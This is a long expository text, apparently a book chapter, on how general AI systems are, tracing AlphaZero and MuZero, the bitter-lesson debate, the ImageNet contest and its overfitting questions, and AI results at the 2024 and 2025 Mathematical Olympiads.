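*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a system can be both general and strong. According to the book, the game-specific approach had worked well for chess and shogi, so it was surprising that one design could play both of them and Go.

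### The match with Stockfish

Chess players and programmers questioned whether the match was fair. AlphaZero played Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, although a newer one was available. Stockfish had a fixed minute for each move, so it could not spend more time on difficult moves, as its developers had programmed it to do. It had one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, which is very little for 64 parallel search threads. Each of these conditions could have hurt Stockfish. *truth from zero* (2017), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, called the paper sketchy and pointed out that DeepMind had released only ten of the 100 games, all wins it had selected.

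AlphaZero and Stockfish were also hard to compare because AlphaZero ran on chips made for neural networks, which Stockfish could not use. VentureBeat likened AlphaZero's four TPUs to a workstation with several powerful graphics cards.

DeepMind repeated the match for the full paper, published in December 2018. According to DeepMind (2018), Stockfish now ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship. It had 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions. Each side had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. Over 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book.

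The rerun confirmed that AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, but by less than the first match had suggested. AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match, a lead of about 100 Elo points, and 57% in the second, a lead of about 52. The critics were therefore right that the first match measured its strength poorly. The result mattered less to the question of generality. AlphaZero used a method first devised for Go and no chess knowledge beyond the rules, so even a draw with Stockfish would have been nearly as good evidence that the method transferred.

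### MuZero: learning the rules

AlphaZero still needed the rules to look ahead. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced them with a learned substitute. MuZero has three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

MuZero uses three learned functions. The first turns an observation, such as a board or a game screen, into a list of numbers $s^0$. The second takes that list and an imagined action $a^1$, and predicts the immediate reward and the next list. The third predicts good moves and the eventual outcome from a list. The tree search runs on these lists, which need not resemble a board because training only requires accurate predictions of rewards, moves and outcomes.

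MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game, because the program has to learn that nothing further happens. The game still supplies the legal moves in the current position and the final result, so "without the rules" describes only the lookahead.

MuZero slightly surpassed AlphaZero at Go and matched it at chess and shogi. It was also trained on 57 Atari games using images of the screen. Its median score across those games was 2,041%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. It beat the previous best method on 42 of the games but scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human tester scored 4,753 points.

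| | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | AlphaZero (2017–18) | MuZero (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 30 million positions | none | none | none |
| Hand-made features | yes | no | no | no |
| Rules in the lookahead | supplied | supplied | supplied | learned |
| Tree search | built in | built in | built in | built in |
| Training | Go only | Go only | separately for 3 games | separately for 60 games |

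MuZero still had some game-specific tailoring. The chess version received the last 100 board positions instead of eight so that it could predict draws correctly, a change that required knowing how draws arise in chess. The Atari version had a different input network and used 50 simulations per move instead of 800. Adding a game mainly required machine time. Each board game took 1,016 TPUs, while an Atari game took 40 TPUs for 12 hours and about ten years' worth of continuous play.

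### Was AlphaZero a blank slate?

In its papers, DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treats cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have minimal innate algorithms and no innate representations or knowledge.

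By this standard, AlphaZero started with a great deal built in. Its programmers supplied the tree search, the rules and the board encoding. Its convolutional network applied the same pattern detectors at every point on the board, a design that builds in the assumption that a local pattern means much the same wherever it appears. The engineers, several of whom knew Go very well, also chose to exploit the board's symmetries in AlphaGo Zero but not in AlphaZero, because chess lacks them.

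Marcus compared AlphaGo with DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which had no rules, no game-specific features and no tree search. He suspected that the Atari program would have failed at Go. If so, part of AlphaGo's superiority came from its extra structure, and the project showed "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with". He also pointed out that a person who knows Go can play on a board of another size or try to lose on purpose, while AlphaZero would need retraining.

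Marcus then argued, more speculatively, that AI in general needs more innate structure, perhaps including representations of objects, causality and sets. He admitted that this argument was weaker, since nobody had systematically tested which kinds of built-in knowledge help across many problems. In a 2017 debate with Marcus, the deep learning researcher Yann LeCun said that none of the ten items on Marcus's list had to be innate. Others replied that evolution is itself a kind of learning. Marcus answered that this broadens the word "learning" to cover both sides of the debate, and that evolution builds prior knowledge into organisms.

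MuZero supports both sides in part. Marcus had said that AlphaZero depended entirely on programmers to embed the rules, and MuZero showed that a similar program could learn them. He had also predicted that handling both Atari and board games would probably require more innate machinery than either of DeepMind's systems had. MuZero did combine AlphaZero's tree search with the Atari system's screen input, and it added a learned model. In Go, much of the playing strength still comes from search. AlphaGo Zero's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055 when it played its network's first choice without searching.

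Marcus was right to object to the phrase "blank slate", and DeepMind's own lists of built-in knowledge support him. But a system can have a lot of innate structure without much task-specific engineering. Tree search and convolution are useful for many problems, whereas AlphaGo's ladder feature is useful only for Go. DeepMind had steadily removed the task-specific structure and kept most of the general structure.

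### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) places these programs in a much older pattern. It argues that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first and is satisfying, but that progress then stalls. The breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning, which can use ever more computing power. Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of it can improve their systems almost only by adding knowledge, but the amount available grows enormously over a few years.

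His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In chess, deep search on special hardware beat methods that tried to capture human understanding. Go researchers spent years trying to avoid search, but succeeded only after they combined search with self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied on such knowledge even less. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

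The Go programs fit Sutton's account well, since the network trained on human games started ahead and then fell behind. Chess fits less neatly, because Deep Blue relied on hand-set chess knowledge as well as on search. Stockfish later combined learning with hand-engineering. Its developers added a small neural network to judge positions in 2020 and eventually dropped the hand-written evaluation, but they kept a search full of chess-specific shortcuts.

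Six days after Sutton's essay appeared, Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had moved to a different part of the work. People designed convolutional networks so that they would not have to learn from scratch that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and people still had to find a suitable network design for each new problem. Brooks added that learning from massive datasets is unlike human learning, and that the growth in cheap computing power on which Sutton relied was slowing.

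The three positions lead to different predictions, none of them dated. Sutton's implies that as computing gets cheaper, systems with less built-in knowledge will overtake those with more, even in areas where experts now have the advantage. On Brooks's view, each advance will still need new human design, and ignoring what people already know will waste computation. Marcus would expect AlphaZero's method to work on similar games and become less effective on problems less like them. MuZero's results support Sutton's position on rules and features, but DeepMind needed a new algorithm to get them, as Brooks would expect. The failure on *Montezuma's Revenge* shows that the method had limits even within video games.

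Language models have since divided people who accept the bitter lesson. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* describes the lesson as a contest between methods that scale with computation and methods that rely on specialised human expertise. By that description, language models are a clear success for the lesson, because nobody writes rules of grammar or chemistry into them. Cook, in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, mentions an article that called Grok 3, a 2025 model from xAI, another win for the lesson. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scale plus general methods keeps winning, but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for this to continue, and what researchers should do when current methods bring diminishing returns.

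Sutton is more doubtful. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 essay he wrote with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, argued that learning from human data was approaching its limits in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that future systems would learn mainly from their own experience. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but also put in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

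The disagreement is about what counts as built-in knowledge. Language models have very little if the term means rules that an engineer writes for one task, but more than any earlier system if it includes everything people have written. Their training resembles that of the original AlphaGo, which first copied human moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. In Go, the version trained without human games overtook its predecessor within days, but Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate and score millions of games by itself. Most uses of language have no exact rules or clear winner, and no system trained without human text has yet replaced language models.

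## ImageNet: learned features against hand-designed ones

Photographs, like most uses of language, have no exact rules, so a program cannot learn to recognise a dog by playing against itself. People have to supply labelled examples. Until 2012 most computer vision researchers thought that people also had to design by hand the features a program should look for in an image. That year the entrant that relied least on hand-designed features won the ImageNet contest, the field's main one, by about ten percentage points.

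### The contest and its scoring

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, sorted by workers recruited online into about 22,000 categories. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly competition on part of the collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules and early results. Teams received about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, including strawberries, schooners and more than 120 breeds of dog. Their programs then labelled at least 100,000 new images. The older PASCAL VOC contest had only 20 categories.

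Each photograph carried one label, although many showed several things. If a picture contained a strawberry and an apple, a program could not tell which of them the label named. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image and measured the top-5 error:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j \le 5} d_{ij}.$$

$N$ is the number of test images, and $d_{ij}$ is 0 if guess $j$ for image $i$ matches the label and 1 otherwise. A program that answers "apple, fig, strawberry, plate, spoon" gets the strawberry picture right. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%. The top-1 error counts only the first guess.

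### Descriptors against pixels

For the winning systems of 2010 and 2011, engineers first chose a descriptor, a formula that summarises a small patch of the image. The best known, SIFT, counts how many edges run in each direction. The program applied the descriptor to many patches, combined the results into one long list of numbers for the whole image, and passed the list to a simple classifier. The classifier learned from the labels how to weigh the numbers for each category, but the descriptors stayed as their designers had written them. A team led by NEC won in 2010 with an error of 28.2%, and Xerox's European laboratory won in 2011 with 25.8%. In 2012 the best system of this kind, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%. The organisers had changed some of the categories, so the years are not exactly comparable, but progress had slowed.

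The 2012 winner, now usually called AlexNet, had an error of 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes it as a neural network with eight layers and 60 million weights. It took the pixels' colour values as input, with no hand-designed descriptors. The first five layers were convolutional, like those in DeepMind's later Go programs. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. During training, the first layer developed detectors for edges and patches of colour that nobody had programmed.

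The other teams quickly changed their methods. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and most of them used convolutional networks. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later winning errors in this table and notes that the classification contest ended after 2017.

| Year | Winner | Approach | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | hand-designed descriptors | 28.2% |
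| 2011 | Xerox | hand-designed descriptors | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | learned features | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | learned features | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | learned features | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | learned features | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | learned features | 2.25% |

### What people still tuned

AlexNet included some task-specific engineering. Its designers enlarged the training set with cropped and mirrored copies of each image, and shifted the colours at random. This in effect built in the knowledge that a dog is still a dog when it faces the other way or stands in different light. Without the cropping and mirroring, they would have had to use a much smaller network. At test time the program also averaged its predictions over ten crops of each image, which reduced the top-5 error on the 2010 test images from 18.3% to 17.0%.

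They also chose the network's structure by trial. Removing one of the middle layers raised the top-1 error by about two percentage points, while adding a step that evened out the strength of neighbouring signals lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points. They reduced the size of the training adjustments by hand whenever progress stopped. The winning entry combined several networks. One network had a top-5 error of 18.2%, averaging five lowered it to 16.4%, and adding two more that had first been trained on all of ImageNet lowered it to 15.3%.

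The single network would still have beaten Tokyo's entry by eight points. Most of the tuning was not specific to particular objects, and the team could use almost the same network on a different version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories. Its top-5 error there was 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best published result. So the method was general in the first sense, although the network had to be trained separately for each set of categories.

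In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the three researchers wrote that hand-engineering by an expert does not scale as well as a powerful general-purpose learning procedure. Sutton made a similar argument two years later in *The Bitter Lesson*. But the researchers also credited the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the ImageNet team with providing something essential that had been missing, a labelled dataset large enough to show what neural networks could do. The victory had needed an enormous amount of human work, most of it spent on labels that other researchers could reuse.

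### Whether the features worked elsewhere

A program that scored well on ImageNet's 1,000 categories could still have had only a narrow skill. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes a vigorous debate about this at the contest's 2012 workshop. The main question was whether the result would carry over to object detection on PASCAL VOC, where a program must find every object in a scene and draw a box around it. Detection had improved little between 2010 and 2012.

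Girshick and colleagues tested this directly. Their program proposed about 2,000 regions in each image, stretched each one to a standard size, and ran it through a copy of AlexNet that had trained on ImageNet. Simple classifiers, one for each category, used 4,096 numbers from one of the network's last layers to decide what the region contained. The usual score for detection, mean average precision, falls when a program misses objects or reports ones that are not there. On the 2007 version of PASCAL VOC, the best-known hand-designed system scored 33.7%. The ImageNet features scored 46.2% without adjustment and 54.2% after fine-tuning on PASCAL images.

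That comparison involves two quite different systems, so some of the gain could have come from the region proposals. Another test on the 2010 version removes this doubt because both systems used the same method to propose regions. The older system, which described the regions with SIFT and similar formulas, scored 35.1%, while the fine-tuned network scored 50.2%.

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, went further from the original task. They took OverFeat, a network similar to AlexNet trained on the 2013 contest data, kept its weights fixed, and trained only a simple classifier on its output for each new task. They reached 69.0% accuracy on 67 kinds of indoor scene, such as bakeries and prison cells, against 64.0% for a system that took weeks to tune. They reached 61.8% on 200 bird species, against 56.8% for the best method without a neural network, and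 86.8% on 102 kinds of flower, against 80.7%. The competing bird system also had the positions of parts such as the beak marked in its training images, and the competing flower system had the flower cut out from its background.

These wins depended on adding cropped and rotated copies of the training images. Without them, Razavian and colleagues' system did worse than the best older method on scenes, birds and flowers. Still, the adjustment was the same for all three tasks and took far less work than designing a new system for each.

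This evidence is much of the reason the 2012 result mattered. A network trained to name objects in photographs produced features that also helped in recognising scenes and species and in detecting objects, whereas Deep Blue's 8,000 chess patterns were useless outside chess. The network was not a general system in the second sense, since every new task needed labelled examples and a new classifier. But other teams could build on one trained model instead of starting again, which they could not do with DeepMind's chess, shogi and Go networks.

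### Who had authority in the field

The result also changed whose expertise was valued. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) trace the long conflict between AI researchers who wrote explicit rules and those who trained networks. They write that between 1995 and 2007, conferences rejected papers on neural networks and funding was scarce. Many machine learning researchers preferred methods that were mathematically guaranteed to find the best solution in training, and neural networks had no such guarantee. When the main machine learning conference rejected the neural network researchers' papers in 2007, the researchers organised their own event and drove participants to it.

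Cardon and colleagues argue that neural network researchers won by getting systems judged on how well they predict on large amounts of real data, a standard that ImageNet suited well. A computer vision researcher they interviewed remembered the leading figures at the 2012 announcement as "floored", because about ten years of careful feature design had suddenly lost its value. When asked, Yann LeCun reportedly said that the winning network did not differ fundamentally from his networks of the 1980s.

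The interviewee told this story for effect, and some of it is doubtful. He described Krizhevsky as a young programmer who knew nothing about computer vision, but Krizhevsky had written his 2009 master's thesis on learning features from small images. The interviewee's error rates were also slightly off. The broader history is better supported, since the following year's entries show the switch to neural networks.

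Cardon and colleagues think that human design remained but moved into the structure of the network, in choices about how many layers to use, how to connect them, and how to train them. These choices relied on trial and error and on a skill closer to a hacker's than a mathematician's. Brooks later made a similar objection to Sutton, but Cardon and colleagues also argue that specialists in areas such as edge detection lost influence to people who could make a large network train on two graphics cards.

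### "Better than human" in 2015

Russakovsky and colleagues had also measured human error on the ImageNet test. Their web page showed a test image next to all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. Untrained people did badly, largely because they did not know which categories existed, so the researchers used two annotators who practised first. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 with an error rate of 5.1%. The second practised on 100, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%.

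The 5.1% often quoted as the human error rate is therefore one person's score. That person did better than GoogLeNet, the best machine of 2014, which had an error of 6.8% on the same 1,500 images. The human score partly depended on knowing the categories, since about 37% of the person's errors came from confusing similar breeds or species and 24% from not thinking of the right category. GoogLeNet had more trouble with small or thin objects and with photographs that had passed through a colour filter.

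In February 2015 Microsoft researchers reported a top-5 error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, which called this the first published result to surpass humans on the challenge. The paper cautioned that the result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general. *Introduction to Computer Vision* instead credits ResNet, which beat humans by a much wider margin later that year with an error of 3.57%.

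Microsoft's margin over the human annotator was too small to mean much. A score of 5.1% on 1,500 images has a sampling error of about 1.1 points, so the annotator's true rate could have been from about 4% to 6.2%. The 0.16-point margin equals between two and three images in that sample. The scores of two annotators who differed so much are also weak evidence of how a typical person, or a well-practised expert, would do.

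Other companies were soon competing over similarly small differences. According to Zbigatron, a computer vision blog, Google reported 4.82% and the Chinese company Baidu 4.58%. In June, ImageNet (2015) announced that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit results to the test server at least 200 times between late November and mid-May. The limit was two a week, or about 48 over that period. The team had made more than 40 submissions in five days in March.

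Submitting often helps because each score gives some information about the hidden labels. A team can pick the best of many nearly identical systems, or use the scores to decide what to try next. If 200 systems were equally good and made independent mistakes on 100,000 images, the luckiest would score roughly 0.18 percentage points better than its true accuracy. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.24 points. Similar systems make similar mistakes, which would reduce the effect of luck, but the calculation also leaves out any improvement the team made by learning from earlier scores.

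The organisers said that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the company not to submit for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised, but told AIwire (2015) that the rule's wording seemed to limit each individual, not each team. Baidu at first called the breach an honest mistake. Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that it then dismissed a team leader for directing junior engineers to exceed the limit. An article in The Conversation compared the breach to sneaking a look at the answers and doing it again when nobody noticed. It also objected to treating machine learning as a sport, as McCarthy had objected to treating computer chess as one.

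### A new test set

Baidu's team had tuned its system to the test images over a few months, and the whole field might have been doing the same more slowly. For years, researchers had compared their designs on the same images and kept whatever scored best, so part of the steady fall in error could have been specific to those images. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected 10,000 images of about the same age from Flickr, the original source, and had online workers check them under the original instructions.

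Every model did worse on the new images, with top-1 accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points. The best model fell from 83% to 72%, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. Chance cannot explain drops this large, because accuracy measured on 10,000 images is precise to within about one point.

If researchers had fitted their models to the old images, the later models should have lost the most, since they came after more rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and top-1 accuracy on the new images closely followed a straight line:

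$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%.$$

A model that scores 70% on the old set scores about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% on the old set scores about 68.6%, so a ten-point improvement on the old images corresponds to about eleven points on the new ones. On the new set, AlexNet still scored well above a system built on hand-designed descriptors, 44.0% to 24.1%, though that system was a weaker version of the ones that competed in 2012.

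Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, the scores almost exactly matched the originals. The drop is therefore poor evidence that the field was wrong about which methods were better, but it is good evidence against treating a score as a fixed level of ability, since a small change in how people select the photographs can erase five years of gains. The drop also weakens the 2015 claim. The best model's top-5 error on the new images was about 10%, roughly twice the well-known human figure, but people might also have found the new images harder, so this does not show that humans are better.

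### Models that did not train for the test

General image-and-language models can now classify ImageNet photographs without training on the contest's labelled images. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and their captions from the web. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with 1,000 short descriptions, such as "a photo of a schooner", and picks the closest match. Its first guess was right 76.2% of the time, matching ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all 1.2 million labelled images. CLIP is general in the second sense, because the same trained model can sort photographs into any categories a person can describe.

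OpenAI still did some tuning, gaining nearly five points by improving the wording of the descriptions and averaging across 80 versions of it. But on the new test set, CLIP fell to 70.1%, while an older network with the same original score fell to 64.3%. On a set of sketches of the same objects, CLIP scored 60.2% and the older network 25.2%.

In 2025 the best chat models that accept images, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, still scored well below the best dedicated classifiers on the ImageNet test. Those classifiers get more than 90% of first guesses right. The more general method had won the contest in 2012, but the more general models of 2025 were worse than specialized ones at classifying images, although they could also answer questions about the photographs, which no contest entrant could do.

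## Olympiad mathematics: from AlphaProof to general language models

Automatic checking is harder in mathematics than in Go, where a program can score its own games, but easier than in image recognition, where people have to label the photographs. A computer can check a proof only if it is written in a formal language designed for that purpose, and mathematicians write nearly all their proofs in ordinary prose. DeepMind's first medal-level olympiad system, in 2024, worked in such a formal language. A year later, language models scored higher with proofs written in prose.

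The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students that began in 1959. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems with pen and paper. Graders score each proof from 0 to 7, so a perfect total is 42. A correct answer without a proof earns at most one point. About the top 8% of contestants win gold, so the cutoff depends on how the students do. It was 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. The problems are new every year, so they cannot be in a model's training data if training ended before the contest.

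### Rules for a machine contestant

Around the end of 2019, a group of researchers announced the IMO Grand Challenge, a challenge to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. To avoid arguments about marking, they proposed that the AI receive each problem and write its answer in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, so that a computer could check every step. The AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund launched in November 2023, instead reserves $5 million for the first model to reach gold-medal standard in a competition it approves, according to its *About the Prize*.

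| | IMO Grand Challenge (proposed) | AIMO Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | in Lean | in the format human contestants get |
| Solutions | Lean proofs that a computer can check within 10 minutes | human-readable, marked by experts |
| Partial credit | none | by the usual olympiad criteria |
| Time | 4.5 hours per three problems, unlimited computing power | not specified |
| Internet | forbidden | not specified |
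| Openness | open source, public before the first day, easy to reproduce | public sharing required before any award |

Most of the Grand Challenge rules make a result easier to verify. Lean checks the proofs, so no human judges are needed. The system must be released before anyone has seen the problems, so its builders cannot adjust it to them. It also has no internet access, which stops it from looking up solutions posted after the exam.

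None of these rules requires a general system. A program that could solve only olympiad problems could win, however many years its builders had spent on it. The Lean rule even works against generality, because people have to translate the problem for the machine, and a model that can explain its proof only in English cannot enter. The AIMO Prize requires entrants to read the problem themselves, which takes some command of ordinary language, but it also sets no limit on olympiad training, and it relies on human graders.

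In *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge*, Rute (2021) asked how the IMO Grand Challenge would work. Daniel Selsam, one of the organisers, replied that the open-source rule might be unworkable if the winning network were an organisation's only billion-dollar model. He also bet that the committee would accept a win in ordinary language that bypassed Lean.

Selsam also thought that a system that taught itself, as AlphaGo Zero had done, would deserve all the credit. In his view, one that learned from the Lean community's proofs and used its tools should share the credit with them. Much of a Lean proof consists of short commands, called tactics, that carry out many steps at once. When GPT-f, an early theorem-proving model from OpenAI, wrote the single command "simp", it relied on thousands of lines of other people's code and about ten thousand small results that users had marked for use in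 simplifying expressions.

### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialised systems that attempted the 2024 problems. AlphaProof handled algebra, number theory and combinatorics. It combined a language model with the AlphaZero algorithm, which was possible because Lean gives mathematics exact rules and a clear result, as in a board game. The language model suggested steps, a search explored them, and AlphaProof trained on every proof that Lean accepted to prepare for harder problems.

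Because there were not enough human-written Lean proofs to train on, DeepMind fine-tuned one of its general Gemini models to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof spent weeks before the contest trying to prove or disprove millions of statements. If a contest problem asked for a number or a formula, AlphaProof proposed candidate answers and tried to prove or disprove each one.

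AlphaProof also continued training during the contest. It generated variations of the problem it was working on, learned from proving them, and repeated this until it found a full solution. Practising on variants of the question is about as specific as preparation can be, but the system generated the variants itself, and the same procedure could be applied to any problem that can be stated in Lean.

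AlphaGeometry 2 solved only geometry problems. A language model suggested additions to the diagram, and a rule-based program worked out what followed from them. DeepMind had trained the language model from scratch on artificial examples. On Problem 4, the model proposed an extra point that created a right angle and several pairs of similar triangles, which the proof needed. The system could solve 83% of the IMO geometry problems of the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for the first AlphaGeometry.

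People first translated the six problems into a formal language by hand. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translation. AlphaProof solved three others, taking up to three days on some, and failed on both combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both mathematicians with IMO gold medals, gave the four solutions full marks. The total of 28 points was one short of the gold-medal threshold.

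AlphaProof was general mainly in its method, since AlphaZero's way of learning had now worked outside board games. The trained system could only do mathematics in Lean. In a preview of the 2025 contest, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged that AlphaGeometry 2 was too specialised for its results to be much evidence about AI in general.

Epoch AI was also unimpressed by AlphaProof's best-known success, Problem 6, which only five students solved. AlphaProof repeatedly applied the property given for the function, in what amounted to a long case-by-case analysis, whereas a person would normally build up abstract facts about the function. The graders' guide contained seven solutions, none like this one. Like the complaint about Deep Blue's brute force, this criticism does not undermine the result itself, since the proof was valid. Whether the approach would work elsewhere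 was a separate question, and Epoch AI thought that it would not work on most interesting mathematics.

Epoch AI gave little weight to the three days, because engineers can usually speed up a system once it works. But the formal systems of 2025 were still slow. The mathematician Emily Riehl reported in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the start-up Harmonic had produced Lean proofs for five of that year's problems and ByteDance for four, but their systems had needed specially written questions and days of computation.

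### Two gold-medal scores in ordinary language

For the July 2025 contest, OpenAI and DeepMind each instead had a language model read the official problems and write its proofs in English under the contest's time limits. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, so both scored 35, the gold cutoff. Twenty-six of the 630 students scored higher.

In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the programmer Willison (2025) reprinted the announcement by OpenAI's Alexander Wei. Wei wrote that the company had reached gold-medal level "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in letting a model compute for longer on each problem. His colleague Noam Brown wrote that "this isn't an IMO-specific model" and contrasted it with earlier systems for Go, poker and other games, whose builders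 had spent years on one narrow domain.

Wei's claim was about the method, while Brown's was about the trained model. A general method could still produce a model that was good only at olympiad problems, and the model could be general even if OpenAI had given it a great deal of extra mathematics. Outsiders couldn't test either claim because OpenAI published the proofs but not the model.

OpenAI disclosed some of its preparation. Brown said that the team had collected and selected high-quality mathematical data and trained the model on it, and that the data would also go into future models. He said that the model used no tools, did not look up material during the test, and thought for hours, whereas earlier models had thought for seconds or minutes. Another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, said that the company had done "very little" work specific to the IMO and had used no harness. Three former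 IMO medallists marked each proof and had to agree on the score.

DeepMind described more preparation for the contest itself. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) write that the team started from Gemini's Deep Think mode, which explores several possible solutions in parallel and can combine them. The team trained this version further with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and other multi-step problems. It also gave the model a selection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints on approaching IMO questions to the model's instructions.

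The hints were task-specific engineering, though on a small scale compared with the thousands of hours some contestants spend training. The additional reinforcement learning may have mattered far more, but it would have helped with proofs of any kind. Neither company disclosed how many attempts its model made at each problem, how much computing power it used, or how much of its training consisted of olympiad problems.

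### What the 2025 scores were evidence for

Terence Tao, a mathematician who won an IMO gold medal as a boy, responded on the social network Mastodon by imagining a team leader who bends the rules. The leader gives the students several days for each question, or rewrites the questions in a more convenient form. The students may use computers and textbooks, work together and receive hints. The leader submits only the best of their six answers and, if none is good enough, quietly withdraws the team. Tao wrote that students who might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could reliably win gold under some of these altered ones.

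DeepMind's 2024 result had involved the first two changes, and its 2025 model received hints and used something like teamwork. It was unclear how many of the changes applied to OpenAI's result. Tao therefore warned against simple comparisons between models, or between models and students, unless someone other than the competitors had set the test conditions. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. Riehl made a similar point about models that generate many solutions and submit the one they rate highest.

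Tao's objection undermines the comparison with the students more than it undermines the achievement. Extra time and a choice of six answers would help a student who was already close to a medal, but most people would still score close to zero. A company that wants mathematical problems solved can also run a hundred copies of a model in parallel. But the cost matters to anyone who wants to use the model, and neither company disclosed it.

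Tao's questions also remained open after the official marking, which confirmed that DeepMind's proofs were correct but not that a general system had written them. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score its graders had given and praised the proofs as clear and mostly easy to follow. But he said the organisation could not validate the methods, including how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had intervened, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge in a footnote that the review did not cover the system itself.

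People connected to the contest also disliked the companies' involvement. Minutes from the IOI (2025), the programming olympiad, mention an "immense backlash" and list lack of transparency as a main concern.

After the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the 2025 problems were either too easy or too hard to show whether the language models had caught up with AlphaProof. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The models solved the five problems rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, but not the sixth, rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from a US contest, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40.

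Epoch AI also found little that looked new in the proofs. Problem 1 concerns lines that together cover a triangular set of points. A person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, and Chen explains this in one sentence. The language models took paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion.

But the results had surprised Epoch AI itself. Before the contest, it gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve Problem 3 or Problem 6 or produce a clearly creative solution, and two models then solved Problem 3. That problem was unusually straightforward for its position, which partly explains the surprise. Epoch AI credited the models with becoming more reliable, because each had submitted one solution per problem and got five right without a logical gap. This was significant because no program could check those proofs automatically,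 so the models must have learned to meet a standard that people apply by judgement.

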